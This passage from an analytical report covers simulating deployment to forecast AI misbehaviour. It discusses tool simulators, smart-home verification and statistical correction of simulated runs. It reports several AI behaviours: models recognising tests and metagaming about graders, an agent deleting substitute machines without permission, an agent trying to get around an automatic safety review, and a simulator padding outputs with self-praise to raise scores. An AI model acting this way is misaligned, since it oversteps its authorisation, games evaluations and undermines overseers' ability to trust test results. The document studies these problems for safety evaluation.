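The change in conversations never shifted a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. Since the total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The same pattern held for the other large errors. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They don't identify which difference suppressed calculator hacking. The behaviour requires a browser tool, so a small change in how that tool works or how the model learns about it could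 plausibly matter.

A developer can look for this kind of error before the next release, because the check needs only the current model. If that model misbehaves at a different rate in the test environment than with real users in similar conversations, the environment is wrong.

The small effect of changed conversations supports the single-turn approach. GPT-5.4's own conversations include people's reactions to its earlier replies, so if those reactions had mattered much, the first ratio would have been larger. But this evidence comes from neighbouring models in one series, used in much the same way. Even within one model's deployment, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. The researchers therefore suggest using the most recent conversations.

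### Whether models recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with real users. To see whether deployment simulation reduces this problem, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and with several traditional evaluations, including coding tasks and competition mathematics. They had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether each transcript came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade it.

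| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The judge identified traditional evaluations mostly by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Simulated conversations lack those features because real people wrote the messages. When the judge wrongly flagged a real conversation, the user was often testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

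All three rates are slightly lower in the simulation than in real use. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this may be because models tend to mention testing when a tool returns an error or something else unexpected happens. If the simulation contains fewer such surprises, the lower rates reflect a flaw in the simulation that matters for safety, because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

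This comparison used GPT-5.2 on openings from its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, so the new model might notice that it wouldn't have written them and suspect a test. This experiment couldn't detect that effect. The results are good evidence that simulated conversations have no obvious signs of a test, but weaker evidence that a more capable model would find none.

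Test recognition matters more with newer models. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised tests more often. Transformer reports that Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. More realistic tests could help by being harder to recognise.

They wouldn't help with reasoning that graders can't interpret. For example, the grader flags a fabricated fact when the model's reasoning indicates that it is untrue but the reply presents it as true. If models' reasoning stops showing this, the grader will miss the fabrication both before and after release. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

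### Rare failures, new abilities and outside auditors

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model gave catastrophic advice once in ten million messages, a simulation of a million messages would have only about a 10% chance of containing a case, but a service handling 100 million messages a day would produce about ten cases in that time.

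The method also can't support an upper limit on a real failure rate. If none of 200,000 simulated replies were flagged, the rule of three would put the simulated rate below 1.5 per 100,000. The forecast for calculator hacking was almost that low, but the real rate was 21 times higher.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong, then weighting the results to correct for this. This could reveal rare failures that existing conversations can trigger. But if a new model can make payments and its predecessor couldn't, no old conversation will contain a request to pay someone, however they sample. The researchers warn that their results shouldn't be taken as evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

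They also tried to put an upper limit on how common any overlooked kind of misbehaviour could be. Their audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind, and they assumed it would catch any that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. After allowing for up to ten overlooked kinds, they concluded with 95% confidence that none was more common than once in 35,000 replies. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has tested whether the audit catches everything that appears at least ten times.

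Outside auditors rarely have access to a developer's conversations, so the researchers tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers had each of three newer models regenerate the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use WildChat for a rough independent check on a developer's claims, but whether this would work for other companies' models is unknown.

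### Coding agents and invented tool responses

A coding agent can run hundreds of commands to produce a single reply, and each result affects what it does next. Testers can't let an unreleased agent work on live systems, because it might do the damage they want to prevent. They often can't rebuild those systems exactly, either.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the tool responses. They started from about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. The new agent was GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4 played the part of the tools. It had four aids:

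- **The original run.** If the new agent gives the same command as the old one, it can get the same result. For a similar command, the simulator can adapt the recorded result. It can also reproduce temporary faults, such as a lost connection.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run commands on a copy of the code and return the actual output, as long as the commands don't need a network or anything else outside the copy.
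- **A database of past commands and responses.** Examples from other conversations show what each tool's responses usually look like.
- **Read-only access to online services.** The simulator can look up what a network request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the start of a conversation and two versions of the rest, one recorded and one simulated. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

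Alibaba's Qwen Team also found that a simulator needs detailed information about the environment. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the team trained an agent in simulated versions of office software and other tools, then tested it on real ones. The agent's score on one benchmark rose from 32.4 to 36.1 when the simulator had detailed instructions about the hidden state and how the tools should respond, but fell to 31.5 without them.

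OpenAI's sample included only runs for which the company had saved the full state of the code. The method may work less well for tasks that depend mostly on email, shared documents or other people's systems, where there is less to save.

### Why a realistic run can still be wrong

Suppose an agent changes a payment program and runs the tests. In reality one test would fail, but the simulator reports that they all passed. Both outputs look genuine, so a judge who hasn't run the code can't tell which is right. If the agent had seen the failure, it might have fixed the program. In the simulation, it releases the broken version, or a grader passes it for code that doesn't work.

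The simulator avoids this error if it runs the tests on its copy of the code instead of predicting the result. Of the four aids, the copy of the code therefore gives the best reason to trust the simulated consequences. The database of past responses makes an answer look right, but it contains no information about whether this particular program works.

In principle, being impossible to tell apart from reality could still be enough. Suppose some failure is visible in the transcript and occurs at rate *r* in real runs and a higher rate *s* in simulated ones. A judge could use a simple rule: if only one of the two runs contains the failure, call that one simulated, and otherwise guess. This judge would be right with probability

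½ + ½(*s* − *r*).

The best possible judge would do at least as well. So if that judge is right a fraction *a* of the time, the two failure rates can differ by at most 2*a* − 1. If it can do no better than guess, the rates must be equal.

OpenAI's result is far too weak to establish that. The judge was right 50.5% of the time. Even if no judge could do better, the failure rates could still differ by one percentage point, or 1,000 cases per 100,000. That is about three times the rate of the most common misbehaviour in the table of chat results.

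A better judge is very likely possible. The simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may make the same mistakes about how a tool behaves. The researchers also improved the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to fool this judge, although they strengthened the judge too. The agent was GPT-5.4 in the recorded run and GPT-5.5 in the simulated one, and a sensitive judge might have detected that difference even if every tool response had been perfect.

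The Qwen Team trained a simulator for realism by rewarding it whenever a judge thought a reply could have come from a real environment, but the simulator barely improved. Training worked better with a judge that compared each reply with the real one, supplemented by automatic checks. But the simulator then learned to add phrases praising its own output, which raised its scores without making the replies more accurate. Factual accuracy remained the weakest of the five qualities the judge scored.

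*MCP-Persona* (2026) instead writes its simulated tools as code. It tested 14 tools from the workplace app Lark against 50 real records, starting the real and simulated versions from the same reconstructed state. On two measures of text similarity, the simulated responses were about three times as close to the real ones as a simpler simulator's were. Similar wording is useful because an agent needs the right error codes, but it doesn't establish that the tools had the right effects.

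OpenAI has better evidence than the judge's score. When it simulated GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own internal work, the misbehaviour rates were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This test compares verdicts on the agent, as a board would want, rather than how realistic the simulation looks. But GPT-5.4 often repeats the steps it took in the recorded work, so the simulator can often copy the recorded responses.

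A new agent may act differently from the old one. Suppose the old agent only inspected a customer database, while the new one deletes a table. The original run contains no response to that deletion. Read-only access to the database doesn't help much either, because the simulator can't carry out the deletion, and the real database will still show the table if the agent checks afterwards. The simulator has to keep track of the change and work out its consequences, which is where language models did worst in *EnvSimBench*. The original run and read-only access therefore help least with the new, damaging actions that a safety test most needs to cover.

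Some verdicts depend less on whether the simulator gets the consequences of an action right. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes forecasts from simulations of both ChatGPT conversations and internal work. In one of the internal cases, a user had authorised the deletion of three remote machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it substituted three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. A grader can fail this run without knowing exactly what the deletions would have destroyed. The simulator still has to produce errors like the missing machines about as often as real tools do, or the agent will have fewer occasions to misbehave.

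Developers can also use simulations to compare agents. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around an automatic safety review, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of cases. Such attempts are visible in the agent's actions, so that comparison is fairly convincing. Part of the drop in other flags could be because the agent's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

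### Repeating the actions in the real environment

A more direct check is to replay an agent's actions from the simulator in the real environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a version of this check for text-based environments in *From Word to World*. They record how often the agent succeeds in the real environment, how often it succeeds in the simulator, and how often its actions from the simulator succeed when replayed in the real environment.

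*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare two simulators, both based on GPT-5.6 Sol. One was a language model with a plain prompt. The other, Trace2Env, first organises records of earlier interactions into a reference book of commands, rules and real examples. During a test, it keeps a separate account of the current state, and a program checks each proposed change before accepting it. The environments were ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks by typing commands, and SciWorld, a text-based science laboratory.

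| Environment and simulator | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulator | Success of simulated actions when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, plain prompt | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, plain prompt | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

With the plain prompt, at least 94 of the 97 simulated successes in ALFWorld were false. In one example, the agent tried to put down a box of tissues with the command "put", which the real game doesn't accept. The simulator reported that the box was in place, and its outputs for the rest of the run were consistent with that, so nothing in the transcript looked wrong. Trace2Env correctly reported that nothing had happened, and the agent then found the right command, "move".

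Trace2Env did much better in ALFWorld, but in SciWorld at least 31% of its simulated successes were still false. Comparing success rates alone would not have revealed the problem, because the agent performed well in both real environments. In SciWorld, Trace2Env's simulated success rate was 87.5%, within three points of the real one.

The share of false successes can also depend heavily on the agent. Li and colleagues trained a small language model to simulate TextWorld, a text adventure game, using runs by GPT-4o. Several agents, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, then succeeded in every simulated game. When the researchers replayed the agents' actions in the real game, GPT-4.1 still succeeded every time, but GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 69% of the time. The false-clearance rate for task success was therefore 31% for GPT-4o-mini, and a board that had measured it with GPT-4.1 would have expected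 zero.

The simulator was also less reliable in a more open-ended environment. Across seven agents, replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as the agents' real runs in ALFWorld, but 67% as often in WebShop, an online shop with varied products and search results.

*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) builds on this check and also changes how the simulator learns. Training rewards the simulator when its predicted response leaves the next recorded action as likely as it should be, not only when the wording matches. This directs training towards details that affect decisions. The method still relies on the recorded action, so it offers no direct guidance about actions missing from the logs.

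Because replay uses a fixed sequence of actions, an agent that would have noticed an error in the real environment and recovered has no chance to do so. Some of the failures may therefore be unfair to the agent, though they still show that the simulator gave a wrong response. Testers must also be able to reset the real environment after each run. This is easy with a text game, but they may be unable to restore deleted customer records or recall sent emails, and they need to physically check what a device in someone's home did.

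## A smart-home agent checked against a camera

Checking whether an agent really switched off a lamp requires looking at the lamp. In *SimVerity* (August 2026), Zhan, Li and colleagues, a team led from Imperial College London, did this kind of check systematically. They ran the same commands in a simulator and in a real home, then compared the simulator's verdict on each run with what a camera recorded. Both simulators in the study were written by hand, so a safety board can't use the results to estimate how often a learned simulator would be wrong. The board could still use the method on a learned simulator if that simulator accepts the same commands and returns whatever the verdict depends on.

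*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the main simulator, which contains 17 types of household device that follow Matter, an industry standard for smart homes. Hand-written equations update the temperature, light, humidity and air quality every tenth of a second, and the same commands from the same starting state always give the same result. When a feasible request changes something in the home, the agent passes or fails based on the simulated state. A later benchmark, *OmniSmartHome* (2026), still grades agents this way.

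### Matching verdicts one by one

Before a run, the researchers fix the scenario, the property they will check, when they will check it and the instrument they will use. They also record a digital fingerprint of the rules, which would expose any later change.

A scenario can run at three levels: in the simulator, in the home's real control software with virtual devices attached, and in the same software with real devices and a camera. The middle level helps to separate software faults from slow hardware. For each property, the researchers pair the verdicts from two levels and calculate two measures:

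- **Verdict fidelity** is the probability that the two verdicts agree.
- **False clearance risk** is the study's name for the false-clearance rate, the share of simulator passes that fail in reality.

A simulator with high fidelity can still have a high risk of wrong passes. Suppose it correctly fails 90 of 100 scenarios and passes the other ten, five of which fail in reality. Its verdict fidelity is 95%, but half of its passes are wrong.

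Each audit ends in "clear" if the evidence supports the simulator's pass, "escalate" if cases that passed in the simulator failed in reality, or "abstain" if the evidence isn't good enough to decide. Abstentions don't count toward either measure, but the researchers publish how many there were, so a tester can't quietly improve the results by dropping awkward runs.

### Checking the camera first

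A camera that can't tell a lit lamp from a dark one is useless as a check, so the researchers test it first. They record five frames with the light on and five with it off, and take the median brightness of each set. They use the camera only if

|brightness on − brightness off| ≥ the larger of 10 and 20 × noise,

where the noise is the typical distance of a frame from its median. If the two medians are 120 and 80 and the noise is 1.5, the difference of 40 exceeds the required 30. If the noise is 3, the requirement rises to 60 and the camera fails. When a camera qualifies, the researchers fix the dividing line halfway between the two medians, here at 100. A lamp that is fading out therefore counts as off once it has lost more than half of its effect on the image.

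This check rejected real sessions, including one at dusk and one in midday light. A camera can also qualify for one question but not another. The camera in the main home could show whether a light was on, but it took frames too slowly to show which of two lights had changed first, so the researchers abstained in all 20 cases that asked about order.

A board should ask for similar checks on the AI models that grade runs in learned simulators. *FailBench* (2026) tested 13 models that judge whether a robot has completed its task, and two answered "failure" almost regardless of the video. A few videos of known successes would have exposed both. The models' scores on the test also differed more with real footage than with simulated footage, so a developer who tests only on simulated footage may underestimate how much better some models are than others.

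*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) applies the same principle to learned models that predict in an internal code instead of images. Before evaluating a prediction, its audit tests whether the method for reading that code can recover the relevant quantity from real states and detect the effect of a real action. For three models of one type, the readings failed one of these tests in every main comparison, so the audit produced no verdict on those models' predictions.

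### One command, four verdicts

The main calibration campaign had 586 trials in nine sessions. They gave 1,070 comparable pairs of verdicts, because the researchers could grade one trial on several properties. In 240 of the trials, a command switched a single real light on or off. The simulator passed all 240 on every property:

| Property checked | Real failures among 240 simulator passes |
|---|---|
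| The system reports completion when the command returns | 240 |
| The software reports the new state at the chosen moment | 20 |
| The camera shows the new state at the chosen moment | 42 |
| The light is in the right state after settling | 0 |

A smaller pilot shows how the same run can pass or fail depending on the time limit. An agent sent the command to turn off a light, and the researchers checked the result 0.1 seconds later. The simulator passed all five trials and the home's software usually reported that the light was off, but the camera showed it still on every time. The light was off in all five trials a little later, so these runs would meet a requirement that the light go off, but not one that it be off within 0.1 seconds.

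In the main campaign, all the failures on camera came from switching lights off, at delays of up to a quarter of a second. The false clearance risk for that property is 42/240, or 17.5%. This figure depends on the delays the researchers chose, and more trials at the shortest delays would have raised it, so it isn't the rate at which lights fail in ordinary use.

Checking too early can also make a good agent score poorly. When Seo and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on requests that only implied what the user wanted, it often dimmed or brightened lights gradually over two or three seconds. The benchmark checked the lights immediately and gave the model a success rate of 44%. Waiting three seconds raised that to 62%.

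### Forecasting which passes will fail

The researchers then tested whether they could predict false clearances in a situation they hadn't yet measured. They sorted the calibration passes into classes by property, by whether the light was going on or off, and by the route from command to device. If *k* of the *n* passes in a class failed in reality, the estimated risk is

(*k* + ½) / (*n* + 1).

The added terms keep a small sample from producing an estimated risk of exactly 0% or 100%. With no failures in 20 passes the estimate is 2.4%, and with five failures in five it is 92%. If a new case belongs to a class with no data, the forecast uses a broader class. Zhan and colleagues call the full set of estimates a risk profile and froze it before the test.

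In the test, opening or closing a door triggered a sensor, which switched a lamp. The researchers had run this route only with virtual devices. The home's control software, not SimuHome, issued the passes, so the test shows whether the profile can predict failures in the last step to a physical lamp. The camera recorded failures in 7 of 36 passes over three sessions in natural light, and in 31 of 96 over eight sessions with the curtains controlled. No lamp was in the wrong state after settling.

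The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast risk and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. A lower score is better.

| Forecast | First three sessions | Next eight sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the pass (1% risk every time) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Failure rates by route and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Lookup table of measured switching times | 0.164 | 0.034 |
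| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The profile beat the simpler baseline, which uses failure rates by route and delay, in all eleven sessions. It also beat a forecaster who knew the overall failure rate in advance and gave it for every trial, which would have scored 0.157 and 0.219. The profile therefore helps predict which passes will fail. Much of that is probably because this home's lights were slow to go off. The baseline doesn't account for this because it doesn't separate "on" from "off".

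The lookup table stores how long each device takes to switch in each direction. In the first three sessions its average score was worse than the profile's, though the difference could have been chance. Under controlled light, it beat the profile in seven of eight sessions. Zhan and colleagues hypothesise that stored measurements work best when conditions stay the same, and that the profile may work better when conditions change. A company that can measure its own devices should start with the table.

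Eleven wins out of eleven is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the last eight sessions are closer to one experiment repeated than to eight separate tests. They all took place on one day, and six of them had identical outcomes in all twelve trials.

### A second simulator that never disagreed

A company might hope to catch false clearances by running every case in two simulators. Zhan and colleagues tried this, taking their second simulator from *S5-HES Agent* (Siriweera, Rangila and colleagues, 2026). This smart-home simulator is built from templates, device specifications and random models of residents' routines. It also has a language model for setting up homes, which Zhan and colleagues bypassed. They compared both simulators with stored results from 160 of the real light trials.

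The second simulator advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it couldn't evaluate the 40 trials with a check at 0.05 seconds. On the other 120, its verdicts all matched SimuHome's. Both simulators gave a pass to all 21 trials in which the camera recorded the light in the wrong state.

Requiring a pass from both simulators lowers the false clearance risk on camera from 18.75% (30 of 160) to 17.5% (21 of 120), but only by leaving a quarter of the trials without a verdict. For the state reported by the software, the risk falls from 12.5% to zero because all 20 failures were among the trials that the second simulator couldn't assess.

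Neither simulator marked any of these trials as a failure, so they never disagreed. The result shows that two separately written programs can miss the same failures, but not how often this happens. Programs with different physics sometimes complement each other. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) combined two driving simulators to predict failures in a third, which reproduced a particular model car. In four of six comparisons, the combined failure estimates matched the third simulator's better than either simulator's alone did. However, the study didn't test a real car, and its method multiplies the two failure probabilities, so a failure that appears in only one simulator doesn't count. This reduces false alarms, but a board worried about false clearances would instead want a failure in either simulator to lead to a real test.

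High agreement may also come mostly from easy cases. In *SimFusion* (2026), a simple simulator and a more detailed one agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. But both showed a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, and most of their disagreements were in dangerous situations.

Learned simulators trained on the same logs are likely to share more errors than separately written programs. Shared errors can make agreement misleading, as they do when language models are used as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was about as informative as two independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were about as informative as 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed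 only in their random training seed made more similar errors than different models typically did.

Vakalis tested this on five copies of a learned world model, each trained from a different random start. When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, the copies disagreed more where their errors were larger, with a rank correlation of 0.68. With random actions, the correlation was only 0.03. Agreement between the copies therefore barely predicted accuracy when the actions were unlike those in the training data, which is when a tester most needs a warning.

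### When the agent leaves the script

The trials so far used fixed commands, but a live agent chooses its own. The researchers can compare a run with the planned scenario only if the agent takes the planned actions. They decided in advance that at least 80% of an agent's runs had to be comparable.

One agent, which made a plan and then carried it out, matched the scenario in all 32 runs with real lights. The simulator passed all of them, but the camera showed that 12 had failed, again only when the agent was switching lights off. A second agent, which alternated between reasoning and acting, matched the scenario in 23 runs, took different actions in six and did nothing in three. That was below the threshold, so the researchers reported no failure rate for this agent.

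In further tests inside the two simulators, two custom-built agents matched in only 52–88% of runs, depending on the agent and the simulator. A production agent called Hermes, using the same language model, matched every time. One of the custom agents also reached 100% after the researchers switched it to a stronger model, Grok 4.5. The switch also changed the provider and the serving software, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the model.

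Dropping the unmatched runs can hide failures, as can dropping runs on which a simulator gives no verdict. Even if none of the second agent's 23 matched runs had failed, its overall failure rate could have been as high as 28%, because the other nine runs might all have failed. A tester could include those nine by replaying the agent's actions in the real home, which is reasonable with lamps but not with a heater that the agent may have left on.

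### One home and its lamps

The forecasting test covers 132 trials of one task in one home. Zhan and colleagues also ran the audit in an office and a second home, with 120 and 80 trials. They found no false clearances at either new site for completion, reported state or the settled result, although completion had failed in all 240 light trials in the first home. The light-switching software at the new sites waits for a device to confirm a change before reporting it. A false clearance risk measured in one home may therefore be wrong for another with different software. The cameras at the new sites couldn't time changes of less than a second, so the researchers abstained on the brief failures that had been common in the first home.

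Some faults in the first home lasted much longer. After someone turned on a television without using the system, the software kept reporting the old state, for at least about 160 seconds in the two clearest cases. In another test, opening and closing a door 20 times produced 85 recorded changes instead of 40. A simulator that models only what devices are supposed to do would miss both faults.

The researchers worked with lights because a light's failures are harmless. They say a false report would matter more for a device such as a space heater on a smart plug. Delays as short as those in the light trials can also matter for cars, because a car at 100 km/h travels about 7 m in a quarter of a second.

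Matching runs also takes much more work with cars. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) re-ran seven simulated encounters with a hesitating pedestrian on a test track, using a real car and a dummy. In 15 runs of encounters that were safe in the simulator, the car came too close once, passing 1.94 m from the dummy (measured between centres) instead of the simulated 5.85 m. Two other runs of the same encounter were safe, so a single real run can't show whether a simulated pass was right. Even if the 15 runs were independent, one failure would be compatible with a false clearance risk as high as 28%. About eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half-day doing around 25 runs. At that pace, 3,000 runs would take 120 half-days of driving.

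## Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A company that can't afford 3,000 runs on a test track may still manage 100, and it can use them to correct a much larger number of simulated runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) does this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. Researchers have also used the method to sort galaxies by shape. Software labels all the images, people label a few of them, and comparing the two sets of labels on those few shows how far off the software is. In agent testing, the simulated runs correspond to the software's labels and the real runs to the human labels.

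The company draws situations at random from those it wants to certify the agent for. It runs the agent in *N* of them in the simulator only, and in *n* others both in the simulator and in reality. Let *Y* be the real result and *f* the simulated one, each 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then

estimated success rate = average of *f* over the *N* simulated runs + average of (*Y* − *f*) over the *n* matched pairs.

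The first term's average over all the samples the company might have drawn is the simulator's success rate, E[*f*], and the second term's average is E[*Y*] − E[*f*]. These add up to E[*Y*], the real success rate, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is. For example, if a simulator passes every run, the first term is 100% and the second is minus the failure rate in the real trials. The estimate is then the success rate in those trials, the same as it would be without the simulator.

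The errors cancel only if the pairs are a random sample of the situations in question. If the company repeats only daytime runs and the simulator goes wrong at night, the correction will be too small. The developer also can't train the simulator on the same pairs, because the simulator would then match those pairs more closely than it matches new cases.

The agent has to be fixed beforehand too, since picking the best-looking of several versions would again overstate its success rate. Nor can the company reuse an old agent's correction. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) compared a simulator's predictions for one policy with real outcomes for a set of products. The predictions fitted better for products that had operated under that policy than for products under another one, though part of the difference reflects the change of policy itself.

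### What 100 pairs are worth

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of situations, both in reality and in the simulator, but the two disagree in 10% of cases. In half of these the simulator wrongly shows a success, and in the other half it wrongly shows a failure. With 100 real trials alone, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.040. The difference *Y* − *f* is −1 in 5% of cases, +1 in 5% and otherwise 0, so its variance is 0.10. With 10,000 simulated runs added, the standard error becomes

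√(0.10/100 + 0.16/10,000) ≈ 0.032.

A company using only real trials would need about 157 of them to do as well. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs, so using a million simulated runs would raise that number only to 160.

The company can do better by giving the simulator less weight. In the method of control variates, the tester multiplies every simulated result in the formula by a number β, which is 1 in the version above. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best choice of β the variance of the estimate is

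(variance of *Y* / *n*) × (1 − ρ² × *N*/(*N* + *n*)),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. In the example ρ is about 0.69, the best β is about 0.68, and the 100 pairs are worth about 188 real trials. In practice the tester has to estimate β, and doing so from the same pairs adds a very small bias.

With β fixed at 1, a simulator makes the estimate worse when the differences between real and simulated results vary more than the real results do. In the example, this happens when the two disagree in more than about 16% of cases.

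### A robot arm and 120 objects

Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that picks up an object and puts it on a plate. They had trained the arm's control policy on one object, a tomato, and wanted to know how well it worked on others. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to build a 3D model of each from one photograph. They recreated the arm, table and cameras in a conventional physics simulator.

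The robot tried each object from five starting positions, and the researchers scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. A single simulated run predicts a single real run poorly, so they averaged 100 simulated runs per object, starting from positions close to those in the real runs.

For the estimate, they drew 60 of the real objects as matched pairs and added up to 700 objects that existed only in the simulator. Over 100 such draws, the average width of the 90% confidence interval for the mean score fell from 0.187 to 0.160. Since the width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, a test without the simulator would have needed about 82 objects to reach the same width, which agrees with the reported saving of over 25%. The 60 pairs still took 300 runs on the real robot.

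They also tested π0, a general-purpose robot model they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Here each pair was one object at one starting position, and they ran about 2,100 additional simulations.

| Test (60 pairs each) | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
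| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

By the simple formula, the variances in the first row would make 60 pairs worth more than 100 real trials, not 82. The gain is probably smaller because intervals that are guaranteed to hold for small samples have to allow for large differences in either direction.

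In the last row, π0 almost always succeeded, its few real failures were unrelated to the simulated ones, and the simulator gave no benefit. This is a problem for certification because an agent that reaches a safety board should also succeed almost every time.

The experiment also didn't fully meet the random-sampling condition, because the real objects and the simulated-only ones came from different collections. With four starting positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the others. The corrected estimate is therefore near 0.78, although the robot's average real score was 0.825. With only 120 real objects, the gap between the simulated scores could be due to chance. But the simulated-only objects may have been harder, in which case the estimate describes performance on a mixture of objects that nobody intended to certify the robot for. Badithela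 and colleagues say no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

The formula uses only the simulator's results, so it works just as well with a learned simulator. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies it to robot scenes rebuilt with 3D Gaussian splatting. In DreamTrue's open-loop test, the video model's results differed from RoboTwin's in 23 of 240 runs, and the success rate was 40%. With that rate of disagreement, each matched pair would be worth up to 2.5 real trials, though the gain would probably be smaller in a closed loop with a real robot.

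### Driving and language-model agents

*Sim2Val* tests control variates on real driving, using a neural simulator that reconstructs logged scenes. For estimating the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, 138 matched drives and 781 additional simulated ones were as informative as 807 real drives. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, but the policy being tested had also produced the logs, as in Waabi's matched runs, which makes agreement easier. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was 0.07 and the simulator made almost no difference.

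Exact pairs are often impossible to get. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to predict an agent's result from features of the situation, and uses the prediction as *f*. The network can learn from other regions, other simulators or older agents. In one test, which used a closed-loop simulator in place of the road, the network learned from 1,000 results for each of five earlier driving policies, and the researchers then corrected it with 200 results for a new one. The variance fell by 38.4%, so the estimate was as precise as one from about 325 results without the network.

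This is a sound way to use experience with earlier agents. It doesn't assume that the new agent shares their false-clearance rate, because the correction comes from the new agent's own trials. If the new agent behaves very differently, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased.

Testers of language-model agents have mostly used the method to correct errors in grading. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library that uses people's grades of a few conversations or agent runs to correct a language model's grades of many. This does not make the conversations themselves more realistic. If a language model played the customer in all of them, the corrected result accurately measures how the agent treats simulated customers, but not necessarily real ones.

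Real customers can behave quite differently from simulated ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones. These errors could cancel out in one mix of tasks but not in another, so the company needs real conversations from the same mix of tasks for which it wants to certify the agent.

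### Why rare failures still need thousands of real trials

Safety boards usually want a limit on failures, such as 0.1%, and the method helps much less with that. Suppose the agent passes all 10,000 simulated runs, and all 100 matched pairs pass in both the simulator and reality. Every difference is zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. But by the rule of three, the false-clearance rate could still be as high as about 3%, however many simulated runs the company adds. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 matched pairs that all pass in both.

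The approximate intervals in *Sim2Val* and *X4Val* would have zero width in this case, because their width depends on the sample variance. Badithela and colleagues avoid this mistake by using intervals that are valid for small samples. Both driving papers leave the risk of rare, extreme outcomes to future work.

The correction is unbiased, so it is right on average over many samples, but the board sees only one sample. When failures are rare, one sample can give a poor estimate. If the true false-clearance rate is 0.1%, about 90% of samples of 100 pairs will contain no false clearance, and the correction will be zero. About 9% will contain exactly one, and the correction will be one percentage point, ten times too large.

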